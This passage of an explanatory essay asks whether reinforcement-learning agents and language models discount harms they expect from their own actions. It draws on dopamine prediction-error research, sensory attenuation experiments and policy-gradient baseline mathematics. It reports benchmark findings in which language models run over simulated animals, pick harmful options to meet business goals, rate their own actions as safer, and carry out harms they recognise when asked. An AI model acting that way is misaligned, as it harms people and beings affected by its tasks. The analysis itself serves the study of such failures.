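# Do Learning Agents Discount the Harms They Expect from Their Own Actions?

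## The question and the terms it needs

Brains, and many computer programs that learn, respond more strongly to events they didn't predict than to events they did. People experience this as surprise. An unexpected event stirs more emotion and holds attention longer than an expected one, according to research reviewed in *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*. Neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger with a large part in learning, fire more when a reward is better than predicted and less when it is worse. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that they don't respond at all to a fully predicted reward. This is a sensible way to learn, because a learner needs to adjust its predictions only when they are wrong.

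Responding mainly to surprises looks more dangerous as a way for an agent to handle its own side effects. The agent usually knows roughly what its actions will do, so it may respond too little to the damage it expects. This is somewhat plausible, since people feel their own touch less strongly than someone else's, and organisations come to tolerate hazards they know about. Whether it holds for an agent's choices depends on which part of the agent responds weakly.

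### Agents, rewards and a shortcut

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn by trial and error. An agent is anything that senses its situation and picks actions, such as a robot, a chess program or an animal. After an action it receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions, usually a set of probabilities (for example, taking one street nine times in ten and another once in ten). The value of a state or an action is the total reward the agent expects from there on. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, notes that an effective agent chooses by value and not just by immediate reward. Some agents also have a model of their surroundings, which they can use to predict where an action would lead before they try it. These definitions don't require an agent to have feelings,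 and its "response" to an outcome can be just a change in a stored number.

Suppose an agent delivering parcels can take either of two routes. The shortcut crosses somebody's flower beds, with a task gain of 10 and damage worth 4 on the same scale. The long way has a task gain of 7 and does no damage. The damage is an expected harm, meaning damage that an agent predicts, or could readily predict, from an action it is considering. The weight on harm, *w*, is how much one unit of damage counts in the agent's choice, where 1 is full weight and 0 is none. The agent scores the shortcut at 10 − 4*w* and the long way at 7. At full weight, the shortcut scores 6, so the agent chooses the long way. It chooses the shortcut if *w* is below 0.75.

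So a fairly mild discount is enough to change the decision here, but only because the two routes are close in value. If the damage were 40, *w* would have to fall below 0.075. An experimenter can learn little about *w* from one choice, since an agent at 0.8 and an agent at 1 both go the long way. To estimate *w* more closely, the experimenter has to vary how much gain the agent gives up by avoiding the damage and see where it switches routes. An agent that gives up 2 units of gain to spare the flower beds, but won't give up 3, has a *w* between 0.5 and 0.75.

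*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this by putting language models, the programs behind chatbots, in charge of simulated tractors. When an animal blocks the route, the tractor stops, and the model can either drive over it using no extra fuel or swerve using a stated amount. One model, Claude Sonnet 5, chose to drive over the animal in 17% of encounters when swerving took 1 unit of fuel and in 38.7% when it took 8. The animals evidently had some weight in its choices, but not unlimited weight.

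### Forecast, weight and response

An agent can take expected harm into account, or fail to, at three stages. Before acting, it forecasts the harm, for example that the shortcut will do damage of 4. When choosing, it gives that forecast a weight. After acting, it registers what happened, and this response may change its stored values or, in an animal, its feelings. Neuroscientists divide choice in a similar way. *Decision-making and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder* describes a framework in which the brain has to encode one value signal when it decides and a separate one when the outcome arrives.

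It is hard to tell the forecast from the weight by watching what an agent chooses, because the choice depends on their product. An agent that forecasts damage of only 2 and gives it full weight scores the shortcut at 8 and takes it. So does an agent that forecasts 4 and gives it half weight. Telling them apart requires finding out what the agent predicts. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2025) did this in *ManagerBench* with language models that had to choose between meeting a business goal and sparing people harm. When asked directly, the models rated the harms much as people did, yet GPT-4o picked the harmless option in only 44% of the scenarios. Simhi and colleagues attribute the failure to the models' priorities rather than their perception of harm, which here means the weight rather than the forecast.

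Surprise enters at the response. A prediction error is the difference between what happened and what the agent predicted. In the simplest learning rule, the agent moves its stored value part of the way towards the reward it received:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, and α, the learning rate, sets how much the value changes. *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* describes the brain in essentially this way, with dopamine neurons carrying the error and a region called the ventral striatum holding the values.

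Now let the delivery agent start out ignorant of the flower beds, so that it values the shortcut at 10. Its reward counts the damage in full, so each trip by the shortcut pays 6. With α at one half, four practice trips by that route go like this:

| Trip | Value before | Reward | Prediction error | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | −4 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | −2 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | −1 | 6.5 |
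| 4 | 6.5 | 6 | −0.5 | 6.25 |

The damage still affects the agent's choices as its prediction errors shrink. At the start the agent prefers the shortcut, but after the third trip it prefers the long way, because it now values the shortcut at 6.5 and the long way at 7. The errors shrink because the agent's forecast of the shortcut's value increasingly accounts for the harm, and the agent chooses by that forecast. A weak response to an outcome therefore does not by itself imply that the outcome has little weight in the choice.

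*The Dopamine Prediction Error* describes a similar transfer in animals, in which learning passes the value of a reward to the cue that predicts it. The prediction remains even after the reward itself stops drawing a response. If the reward is then late, dopamine neurons go quiet at the time it used to arrive and fire when it comes. Pober (2025), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, builds a philosophical argument on the same distinction between expected and received reward. Pober imagines a man who remembers loving a chocolate bar as a child, buys one with his mouth watering, and finds it far too sweet. The reward he expected moved him to buy it, and the reward he received came too late to explain the purchase. Pober concludes that desires belong with expected reward, against an earlier theory by the philosophers Arpaly and Schroeder that tied them to received reward.

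Economists have a related pair of terms. *Measuring happiness under interpersonal comparison* distinguishes decision utility, the weight of possible outcomes in a choice, from experienced utility, the pleasure or pain of the moment. *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) shows how far these can diverge. In its model, a person's satisfaction combines the ordinary worth of an outcome with a sense of gain or loss relative to what the person expected. Shoppers who planned to spend money don't feel the spending as a loss. But if nothing is uncertain, and people settle on the best plan they can expect to carry out, their choices maximise ordinary worth, so the price still counts in full when they decide to buy.

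The worry comes true only if the weak response to expected damage lowers the weight the agent gives to that damage. That could happen if the agent's policy came to depend on how surprising the damage was rather than how large it was. Some training methods subtract an expected reward, called a baseline, before they update the policy, so the exact choice of baseline matters a good deal.

### Other reasons to take the shortcut

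An agent can also trample the flower beds for reasons that have nothing to do with surprise.

Delay can also make an agent count damage at less than its full size. "Discounting" in reinforcement learning normally means preferring present to future rewards, and the standard agent maximises what *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) calls the "expected discounted sum of rewards". With a discount of 10% per time step, damage that occurs three steps after the delivery counts for 0.729 of its size, or about 2.9. The shortcut then scores slightly higher, 7.1 to 7, even if *w* is 1. The same discount would apply to delayed damage from an unexpected source, but not to immediate damage, however well the agent foresaw it.

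Ignorance is another possible explanation. Brazilek and colleagues tested for it by putting rocks in the field. The tractor lost 10 units of fuel if it hit one, and all nine models avoided almost every rock, so they understood the controls and acted on stated penalties. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents carried out 18–51% of the harms, but when asked separately about the pages they had acted on, they answered STOP for 81–89% of the harms they had carried out. Ignorance therefore can't be the whole explanation. It may still be part of it, because agents that were paused at the final click seldom answered STOP when the decisive fact had appeared several screens earlier, so an agent can recognize a harm when asked about it without having forecast it when it chose to act.

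A third possibility is that the reward never included the harm. If the delivery company pays only for parcels, its agent compares 10 with 7, and the 4 doesn't enter the comparison. HarvestBench has a rough counterpart, though it changes an instruction rather than a training reward. One version of the briefing lists moral conduct among the things the crew will be scored on, and a neutral version leaves it out. Under the neutral briefing, all six reasoning models that Brazilek and colleagues compared drove over more than 84% of the animals they met. When moral conduct was listed, five of the six drove over less than 6%. DeepSeek V3.1's reasoning under the neutral briefing included the question of whether it was supposed to avoid animals and the observation that the briefing mentioned no penalty, and it then drove on. This behavior can be explained without referring to the model's expectations.

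Finally, an agent may be indifferent to harm from any source. GPT-4o mini ran over 98.8% of the animals even when the briefing mentioned morality. It also flattened 99% of the hay bales, which did not damage the tractor, while steering around the rocks. This looks like indifference to anything the task does not penalize. GPT-5.6 Terra spared nearly all the animals and flattened 70% of the bales, so it at least distinguished living things from objects. An agent that discounts only the harms it expects from its own actions would still give something up to prevent similar damage that was unexpected or that somebody else was about to cause.

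### "Expected" and "self-caused"

To show that learning agents discount the harms they expect from their own actions, researchers would need to compare two cases in which the harm is the same and the agent predicts it equally well, but gives it less weight in one of them. The agent might give it less weight because it expected the harm or because it causes the harm. Either explanation could be true without the other.

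People expect most of what they cause, because they can predict the results of their own actions almost perfectly, as *Regression to the mean explains perception of action consequences* points out. But they also expect events they don't cause, such as rain after a good weather forecast, and sometimes cause events they don't expect, such as knocking over a vase by accident. *Investigation of sensory attenuation in the somatosensory domain using EEG* separated expectation from self-causation for bodily sensation by varying how far participants expected a stimulation independently of whether they produced it themselves. The brain's electrical response was smaller for self-produced stimulation regardless of expectation. This result leaves open what happens in choice, but the design is the right kind for studying it.

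Testing whether expecting a harm lowers the weight an agent gives it takes some care, since two agents with the same forecast would seem to expect the harm equally. The test can instead vary how long each agent has held its forecast. Two delivery agents are at the fork, both certain that the shortcut will do damage of 4. One has planned on that damage for weeks, while the other set out believing the shortcut was harmless and has just learned the truth. The agents differ only in their histories. If the first takes the shortcut and the second goes around, expectation has lowered the weight given to the harm.

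Such a split is at least coherent. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, preferences depend on what a person expected in the recent past, and they lag behind when beliefs change. Treat damage as one of the things the agent compares with its expectations, add the sense of gain or loss to the ordinary score, and let losses count double. The agent that had expected a gain of 10 and damage of 4 scores the shortcut at 6, since nothing departs from its expectations. It scores the long way at 7, minus 6 for the 3 units of gain it forgoes, plus 4 for the damage it avoids, which makes 5. It keeps to the shortcut. The agent that had expected a gain of 10 and no damage scores the shortcut at 6 − 8 = −2 and the long way at 7 − 6 = 1, and goes around. (Kőszegi and Rabin were writing about shoppers and taxi drivers, and an agent free to settle its plan beforehand would still pick the long way, at 7 against 6.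 The discount appears only once the shortcut has become what the agent expects to do.)

A test of the claim about self-causation should compare cases that have the same history but differ in who causes the damage. In one case, the delivery agent can give up 3 units of gain to keep its own wheels off the flower beds. In the other, it can give up 3 units to stop another vehicle that is just as certain to do the same damage. If the agent gives up the gain only to stop the other vehicle, it gives the damage in its own case less weight because it would be causing that damage itself.

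Existing experiments on language models partly answer the question. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) held an action fixed and changed only whether the conversation presented it as the model's own. Models often rated the same action as safer when it appeared to be theirs. This isolates authorship well, but it measures how models judge an action rather than how they choose between actions. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) does measure choice, comparing what a model judges right as an observer with what it does as the agent in the same situation. But the model's task changes along with its role, from judging to acting, so a gap between its judgement and its action can't be attributed to authorship alone. HarvestBench and ManagerBench vary neither expectation nor authorship. In both, the model learns of the harm before it chooses, and the harm follows from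 its own choice, so a low weight on harm could come from expectation, from authorship or from neither.

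## Why people feel the effects of their own actions less

Experiments on touch can more cleanly separate the effect of expecting a push from the effect of causing it, because a machine can deliver the same push that people would otherwise give themselves. When a motor presses on someone's left finger and the person then presses the same finger with their right hand, the second push feels weaker even if the two forces are equal. Psychologists call this sensory attenuation. It is a discount on a self-caused effect, so it is a natural place to look for a discount on self-caused harm.

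### Predicting a sensation and subtracting it

According to the standard explanation, when the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy, called an efference copy, to a forward model, a system that predicts the sensations the movement should produce. When the sensation arrives, the brain subtracts the prediction from it, and the person feels what is left. A push from outside involves no such command, so the brain has no such prediction to subtract and the push feels stronger. Job, Kilteni and Ahmed (2023), in *Action does not enhance but attenuates predicted touch*, give the usual reason for dulling predictable sensations, which is that the senses have limited capacity and this leaves more of that capacity for external events.

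*Why can't you tickle yourself?* (2000) applies this account to tickling. *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures* (Georgie, Schillaci and Hafner, 2019) describes the best-known experiment, by Blakemore and colleagues. Participants moved a robot arm with their left hand, and a second robot turned the movement into a touch on their right hand. They rated this touch as less intense than the same touch from an outside source. The researchers then delayed the second robot by a few tenths of a second, or made its path differ from the left hand's. The touch tickled more as the delay or the difference grew. Participants still caused these touches, so causing a sensation isn't enough to dull it. On the standard account, the sensation also has to match the prediction in time and space.

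In *Attenuation of Self-Generated Tactile Sensations Is Predictive, not Postdictive*, Bays, Flanagan and Wolpert (2006) tested whether people judge a touch to be weak after recognising it as their own. They had participants move one finger to touch the other and unexpectedly miss. The sensation was still weaker, so the dulling must depend on what the brain predicted before the touch. Attenuation is therefore quite different from an excuse people make to themselves afterwards.

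### Returning a push

In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003) tested what happens when two people with this bias take turns pressing on each other's fingers. Six pairs of volunteers each rested their left index finger in a mould, with a force sensor on top. A motor started each round by pressing one person's finger with 0.25 newtons, about the weight of 25 grams. That person then pressed on the partner's finger for three seconds, trying to match the force they had just felt, and the partner did the same. Neither knew the other's instructions.

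The force rose within every pair, by an average of 38% per turn. Over eight turns the average increase was 3.2 newtons, so people trying to be even-handed ended up pressing more than ten times as hard as the motor had. When children fight, each often insists that the other hit harder, and Shergill and colleagues argue that both can be telling the truth about what they felt.

Shergill and colleagues looked for the cause in a second experiment with twelve other people. A motor pressed on each participant's left index finger, and the participant tried to reproduce the force on that same finger, either by pressing directly with the right index finger or by moving a joystick that controlled the motor. Participants were much more accurate with the joystick. Pressing directly added about half a newton, plus 49% of the force they were reproducing, so somebody who matched a 1-newton push correctly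 with the joystick would use about 2 newtons by hand. The researchers conclude that a force feels about half as strong when people produce it themselves.

*Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* gives a more detailed model of this task, in which the brain scales the sensation down using a noisy prediction. If so, people's matches should vary more from trial to trial when they press directly, because noise in the prediction also makes what they feel noisier. Their matches do vary more in the force-matching data.

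The finger-pressing game is the clearest case in which people underestimate their own force and someone else feels the extra force. It is still weak evidence for a low weight on harm, because the instructions asked for equal force, nobody gained by pressing harder, and the participants seem to have tried to comply. They misjudged how hard they were pressing. In the delivery agent's terms, they registered an effect of 4 as something smaller, and the weight *w* could have been 1 throughout.

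The two experiments are also less closely linked than they seem. In the matching task, participants pressed on their own resting finger, and the weakened sensation was in that finger. In the game, they pressed on a partner's finger, which they couldn't feel, so they had to judge their push from their own pressing finger and their sense of effort. Touch also becomes weaker in a moving limb, an effect called gating, which *Predictive attenuation of touch and tactile gating are distinct perceptual phenomena* distinguishes from predictive attenuation. Gating could have contributed as much to the escalation as the forward model did.

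### Trusting the senses less during movement

Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013), in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, dispute the subtraction account altogether. One objection is that it confuses prediction error with perception. If the brain predicts a force of 10 and a force of 10 arrives, the prediction error is zero, but the brain still estimates the force as 10, so it is unclear why the person should feel a weaker force.

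Another objection is that attenuation doesn't track predictability very well. Brown and colleagues cite an experiment on self-triggered sounds in which making the sounds less predictable didn't change the attenuation. The brain-recording experiment on touch in the previous section also suggests this. They also point out that people feel an experimenter's touch less while they are moving, and even up to 400 milliseconds before they start, although a forward model can't predict that touch from the motor command. This last point is weaker than it seems, because some of the studies behind it tested a moving arm or finger, where gating could be responsible.

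An alternative explanation comes from active inference, a theory in which the brain moves the body by predicting that it will move. Suppose someone is about to press a finger down. The brain predicts the sensations of pressing, but sensory signals indicate that the finger is still at rest. If the brain gives these signals enough weight, it corrects the prediction and the finger stays still. If it briefly gives them less weight, the prediction persists and reflexes move the finger until the prediction comes true. This weight is called the signal's precision, and it depends on how reliable the brain takes the signal to be. On this account, people feel their own actions less because the brain has to reduce the precision of sensory signals in order to act.

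Lower precision alone doesn't make a push feel weaker, so Brown and colleagues also assume that people report a cautious figure, the lower end of the range in which the force probably lies. Suppose the brain's best estimate is 2 newtons for both an outside push and the person's own, but the range is 1.8 to 2.2 for the outside push and 1.2 to 2.8 for the person's own. The person would report 1.8 and 1.2 newtons, and would have to press harder to make the two feel equal. A simulation built on this assumption came close to human participants' force-matching results.

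When Brown and colleagues reduced attenuation in the same simulation, the agent hardly moved. Making it more confident in its own predictions got it moving again, and it then perceived its own force accurately, but it also inferred that something outside was pushing back. The researchers compare this with schizophrenia, in which patients do better than other people at the force-matching task and may have the delusion that someone else is controlling their actions.

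In *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations*, Wiese argues that if active inference is right, the brain underestimates how reliable the senses are just before every movement, however reliable they really are. Wiese considers this systematic error useful in itself, because correcting it would either stop the person from moving or lead to worse errors, such as believing in the imaginary force pushing back.

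The argument depends on active inference being true, and Wiese defends the theory partly with a later tickling experiment, in which Van Doorn and colleagues disturbed the path of a self-produced touch without participants noticing. The disturbance made the touch no more ticklish, which is hard for the subtraction account to explain, since the touch no longer matched the prediction. When the researchers told participants to watch for disturbances, the difference between self-produced and outside touches disappeared. Wiese suggests that disturbed touches tickled more in the earlier experiment because people noticed the disturbance and attended to the sensation. Active inference treats attention as a change in precision, so it offers a possible explanation, though Wiese grants that this needs more testing.

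Even if Wiese is right, the useful error is about how reliable signals from the skin and muscles are around the start of a movement. Wiese considers the weakened feeling itself a tolerable by-product of that error. A driver doesn't need to undervalue a flower bed to turn the steering wheel, and the theory doesn't imply that the driver will.

### Whether attenuation has to be learned

If attenuation comes from learning, artificial agents might acquire it too. People show some attenuation very early. Georgie and colleagues report a study in which newborns turned towards a touch on the cheek almost three times as often when it came from someone else as when it came from their own hand. This may still be learned, because by 19 weeks of gestation foetuses open their mouths before a hand arrives, so newborns have had months of practice at predicting their own touch.

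Idei, Ohata and colleagues (2022), in *Emergence of sensory attenuation based upon the free-energy principle*, observed attenuation develop in a simulated robot. They trained its neural network on two situations in which the robot's hand made the same movements. In one, a red object moved with the hand, and in the other, the object moved independently. The network had separate sensory areas for the object's position and for the robot's joints, an area above them that combined the two, and a top level that represented which situation the robot was in.

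Early in training, the responses in the sensory areas grew. They then shrank when the object followed the hand, because the combining area could account for both movements with a single cause. This attenuation was not written into the network's equations. When the researchers broke the link between hand and object halfway through a test, the sensory responses grew again.

Idei and colleagues also tried a setting that gave prior expectations less influence over the network's sensory areas. The network then reproduced its training data with even smaller errors, but it failed to develop normal attenuation. So a system can learn to predict the effects of its own movements very well without responding to them less.

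Garner and Egbert (2022), in *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli*, asked whether an agent that disturbs its own senses needs to predict the disturbance. Their simulated robot had two wheels and two light sensors, and had to reach a light. In the main experiments, half of each sensor's input came from the light and half from the activity of the motor on the same side. They designed this so that a small neural network could, in principle, predict the motor's contribution and subtract it. They then evolved networks over many generations, copying the more successful ones with small random changes.

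The networks tended to control the interference by regulating the robot's movements rather than subtract it, and some came to depend on it to do the task. This is closer to what one would want from an agent with harmful side effects, which should change what it does rather than filter out the signal. The comparison is limited because the interference harmed nobody and the networks evolved only to reach the light. But the result does show that an agent can cope with the effects of its own actions without subtracting them.

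### Whether prediction dulls or sharpens perception

Some psychologists, notably Press, Kok and Yon, think prediction has the opposite effect to the one the standard account describes. Expectations are usually right, so making expected signals clearer should give the brain a more accurate picture of the world. For example, a traveller who expects a friend on the platform will recognise the friend's face sooner than the face of someone they thought was abroad.

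Yon, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Action sharpens sensory representations of expected outcomes*, scanned participants' brains while they moved their index or little finger and watched an animated hand move the same finger or the other one. When the movements matched, the researchers could tell more accurately from activity in visual areas which finger the animated hand had moved, and activity fell in the parts of those areas tuned to the other, unexpected movement. A smaller total response can therefore carry better information about what happened, so a weak response to an expected harm would not imply that the agent had failed to notice it.

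Thomas and colleagues reported that a tap on a resting finger feels stronger, not weaker, if the other hand triggers it without touching anything. They argued that earlier experiments had found attenuation only because both hands felt a touch at once. Job and colleagues tested this in three experiments, with 30 new participants in each. Participants felt a 2-newton tap on the left index finger, then a second tap of 1 to 3 newtons, and said which was stronger.

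In the first experiment, participants triggered the first tap either by hitting a sensor just above the left finger or by moving the right finger through the air towards it. In a third condition they kept still. The tap felt weaker when they hit the sensor than when they kept still. When they moved the finger through the air, the tap felt much the same as without movement, so there was no sign of enhancement.

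Thomas and colleagues had compared moving with a condition in which people prepared to move and then saw a signal to stop. Job and colleagues added this condition in their second experiment and found that the stop signal by itself made the tap feel weaker. This explained the enhancement, because the tap during movement had seemed strong only in comparison with the weakened one.

In the third experiment, the right finger hit the sensor in 80% of trials. In the rest, the apparatus withdrew the sensor without the participant's knowledge, so the finger touched nothing. Even then, the tap on the left finger felt weaker than in the still condition, although the reduction was about 35% smaller than when contact occurred. The main factor was participants' expectation that they would touch their own finger. Predictability alone cannot explain the result, because the tap in the still condition always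 came 800 milliseconds after a tone, so participants could predict that one too.

The evidence therefore favours the view that people feel their own touch less strongly. Yon and colleagues' findings are compatible with this, because they measured how well brain activity distinguished two movements, which could improve even as a sensation weakens. More recent recordings also support a predictive process. *Motor Prediction Reduces Beta-Band Power and Enhances Cerebellar–Somatosensory Connectivity before Self-Touch* reports that just before people touch themselves, one brain rhythm weakens and the brain's touch areas become more closely coupled with the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement.

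The size of the effect depends heavily on the task. In the experiments by Job and colleagues, self-touch made a 2-newton tap feel roughly 0.1 to 0.3 newtons weaker, far less than the halving in the force-matching task. The taps lasted a tenth of a second, while the force-matching presses lasted three seconds. *Behavioural and electrophysiological correlates of sensory attenuation*, which used virtual reality, found that participants perceived their own sounds as weaker but not their own touches.

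*The auditory brain in action*, a review, describes experiments in which self-produced sounds seemed quieter and others in which people detected them better. The intensity of the sounds may explain the difference. In *Regression to the mean explains perception of action consequences*, participants heard tones between 40 and 80 decibels, and they overestimated the loudness of the quiet ones and underestimated that of the loud ones. This tendency was twice as strong when they triggered the tone with a key as when it came at a random moment. But it was about as strong as with the key when they only watched two bars move together and heard the tone as the bars met, so being able to predict the tone was enough to strengthen the tendency, and causing it added little or nothing.

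The average also shifted with experience. When 80% of the tones were loud, a rare quiet one seemed louder than before, and when most were quiet, a rare loud one seemed quieter. There is no evidence yet that people judge harm in the same way, but if they did, they would overrate the small harms they cause and underrate the large ones, rather than discount all harms equally.

### From sensation to harm

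Attenuation of touch is a narrow effect. Participants who used the joystick caused the force and could predict it, yet they judged it fairly accurately. Participants who triggered a tap by moving a finger through the air felt it at full strength. Attenuation was strong when people touched their own bodies, or expected to. Serious harm to others usually happens through a vehicle, a tool or a decision, and the person responsible may feel nothing of it on their skin.

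A fairer test would measure how people respond to pain they have caused someone else. *Obeying orders reduces vicarious brain activation towards victims' pain* (Caspar et al., 2020) reports a similar test. Volunteers could give another person a mildly painful electric shock in return for a small payment. In some trials they decided for themselves, and in others the experimenter ordered them to do it. They knew the shocks were equally strong, but rated them as less painful when following orders. Brain regions that respond to other people's pain were also less active under orders, and the volunteers said they felt less responsible.

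This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if people discounted the harms they cause, since their response should then be dulled most when the decision was most fully their own. The experiment can't settle the question, because the volunteers gave the shocks themselves in both conditions and there was no comparison with watching someone else do it. In the free trials they also chose which shocks to give, and they may have felt differently about those shocks. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that choosing freely numbs people to the results of their actions, and it suggests that feeling less responsible might.

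Neither the shock experiment nor the finger-pressing game measured *w*, because neither varied what participants could gain by hurting the other person. A version of the finger-pressing game could vary this by paying people for each newton of force they add.

Attenuation can affect an agent's choices without changing how much the agent cares about damage. Suppose the delivery agent can detect damage to the flower beds only from the jolt in its wheels. In the finger game, people returned 38% more force than they had received, which implies that they felt their own push at about 72% of its strength. If the agent felt the jolt at the same fraction, it would register damage of 4 as 2.9. After enough trips, it would value the shortcut at 7.1 and the long way at 7, so it would keep driving over the flowers even though it gave full weight to the damage it registered. A camera pointed at the flower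 beds would correct this, because it would measure the damage without relying on the agent's sense of its own movement.

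## When subtracting expected reward hides a harm

Even an agent that measures damage accurately can fail to learn from it, because most learning rules subtract an expected reward from the actual reward before updating the agent. The damage still counts in full if the rule subtracts the same amount whatever the agent did, but it can have no effect if the rule subtracts a separate prediction for each action.

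### A prediction error of zero

The learning rule for the delivery agent treated each trip as a single event. A trip really consists of several steps, and the agent can learn from each one by comparing what it expected beforehand with what it received plus what it expects afterwards. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state before the step, s′ is the state after it, r is the reward during the step, and V is the agent's stored value for a state. The factor γ discounts for delay, and in this example it can be 1, which means no discount.

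Suppose the agent is at the edge of the flower beds. Crossing them does damage of 4 and brings it to the customer's door, with a reward of 10 still to come. An experienced agent has V(s) = 6 at the edge and V(s′) = 10 at the door, so the prediction error for the crossing is δ = −4 + 10 − 6 = 0. As *Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders* points out, the error is always zero if the agent predicts future reward perfectly.

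The stored value still includes the loss, as it did in the four practice trips, so the agent goes the long way. To confirm this, the owner could dig up the flower beds without telling the agent. The next crossing would give δ = 0 + 10 − 6 = 4, whereas an agent that had stopped counting the damage would have an error of zero. When the agent's error is zero, it learns nothing more from the trip. That matters if it also uses errors to choose which memories to replay, but it doesn't change the choice at the fork.

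Schultz, Dayan and Montague proposed in 1997 that dopamine neurons signal an error of this kind. This would explain why their response moves from a reward to the cue that predicts it. *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* adds that the response moves to the earliest such cue. According to *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, the neurons also respond to each cue in a sequence, as the theory requires. The match is less exact for bad surprises, because firing can't fall below zero. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* notes that this gives the neurons a narrower range for signalling them, although the length of the pause in firing carries some of the information. This could weaken learning from losses an animal failed to predict, but it is no reason to think the animal ignores losses it did predict.

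### Subtracting the same amount from every action

Many agents, including language models in the later stages of training, don't choose by comparing stored values. They adjust their policy directly, making an action more likely if it turned out well. A policy-gradient method does this by changing the policy's settings in proportion to

(R − b) × ∇log π(a|s)

where R is the total reward after the action and b is the baseline. The policy π(a|s) gives the probability of action a in state s, and the term with ∇ is the direction in which to change the settings to make that action more likely.

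Suppose the delivery agent has a single setting, its preference for the shortcut, and starts out taking each route half the time. With the usual formula for turning a preference into a probability, the direction is +0.5 after a shortcut trip and −0.5 after a trip the long way. If the baseline is zero, a shortcut trip changes the preference by 6 × 0.5 = 3, and a trip the long way changes it by 7 × (−0.5) = −3.5. The average change is −0.25, so the agent slowly comes to favour the long way, but with large swings in both directions. Subtracting a baseline of 6.5 turns the shortcut's reward into −0.5 and the long way's into +0.5. Every trip then changes the preference by −0.25, which is the same as the average with a baseline of zero, but without the swings.

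The general proof, which Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, trace to work by Williams in 1992, takes a few lines. Let b(s) depend only on the state. Its average contribution to the update, over all the actions the agent might take, is

Σ π(a|s) b(s) ∇log π(a|s)
= b(s) Σ ∇π(a|s)
= b(s) ∇ Σ π(a|s)
= b(s) ∇1 = 0

The first step holds because ∇log π is ∇π divided by π. The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

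This is a very good reply to the worry that learning from surprises makes an agent discount expected harm. The baseline can include any amount of expected damage without changing which route is better. An agent that takes the shortcut half the time expects damage of 2 on average when it arrives at the fork. Removing that expected damage raises the shortcut from 6 to 8 and the long way from 7 to 9, so the long way is still better by 1.

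The proof requires that the baseline not depend on the action the agent took. Tucker and colleagues warn that programmers can accidentally break this condition by fitting the baseline to a batch of trips and then using it to evaluate the same batch. A flexible enough network could memorise the outcomes, so that every reward would equal its baseline and the agent would learn nothing from the batch.

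### Subtracting a different amount from each action

If the baseline also depends on the action and equals the damage the agent predicts, it is −4 for the shortcut and 0 for the long way. Subtracting it reduces the weight on harm, *w*, to 0. The shortcut rises from 6 to 10 and the long way stays at 7, so training reinforces the shortcut.

Here the agent fully discounts the harm it expects, so only unexpected damage lowers the score. If a trip did damage of 6 instead of the expected 4, the shortcut would score 8, because only the 2 extra units would be subtracted. The discount would also grow as the agent learned. If the agent began by predicting no damage and moved its prediction halfway to the true value of 4 after each shortcut trip, those trips would score 6, 8, 9 and then 9.5. The agent would avoid the shortcut at first and come to prefer it as its prediction improved.

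The repair is to add back what the subtraction removed. With φ(s,a) for the action-dependent baseline, the full update is

(R − φ(s,a)) × ∇log π(a|s) + ∇E[φ(s,a)]

where E[φ(s,a)] is the average of the baseline over the agent's possible actions. If the agent takes the shortcut with probability p, this average is −4p, which falls as the shortcut becomes more likely. The correction therefore pushes the agent away from the shortcut by just the amount that the damage should.

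| Baseline | Shortcut | Long way | Average change in preference for the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 7 | −0.25 |
| 6.5 for both routes | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Predicted damage of each route | 10 | 7 | +0.75 |
| The same, with the correction | 10 | 7 | −0.25 |

Researchers wanted action-dependent baselines because, in theory, they make updates less noisy without biasing them. Tucker and colleagues tested this on simulated robots. They split the noise into three parts, which come from the states the agent visits, the action it picks, and what happens afterward. An action-dependent baseline can remove only the noise from the action, and a baseline that depends on the state alone already removes much of that. The learned action-dependent baselines reduced the noise no further than the state-only ones did.

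Several earlier papers had nevertheless reported large gains, so Tucker and colleagues examined their code. The code for one method, Q-Prop, divided the first term of the update by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread, but mistakenly did not divide the correction. When they fixed this, Q-Prop did no better than the standard method it was meant to improve on. The faulty version had done better than both the fixed version and the standard method on two simulated robots.

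In the delivery agent's case, the same slip of dividing the first term by a standard deviation σ and leaving the correction alone would give damage a weight of σ. While the agent takes both routes equally often, the adjusted rewards of 10 and 7 have a standard deviation of 1.5, so the damage counts for too much. As the agent settles into a habit, σ shrinks, so the coding error can produce a real discount on habitual harm. Once the agent takes the shortcut on more than about 93% of trips, σ is below 0.75, and training pushes it further towards the shortcut.

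Nothing in those robot tasks counted as harm, and the biased program got higher scores, so a team looking only at scores would have had no reason to change it. Tucker and colleagues expect action-dependent baselines to help most where a single action can have a huge effect, such as stepping off a cliff. In such tasks, an agent can do serious damage with one action, so leaving out the correction would be especially dangerous.

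### Comparing runs within a group

Developers often train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no stored values. The model produces a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. To get an answer's advantage, GRPO subtracts this baseline from the answer's reward and usually divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

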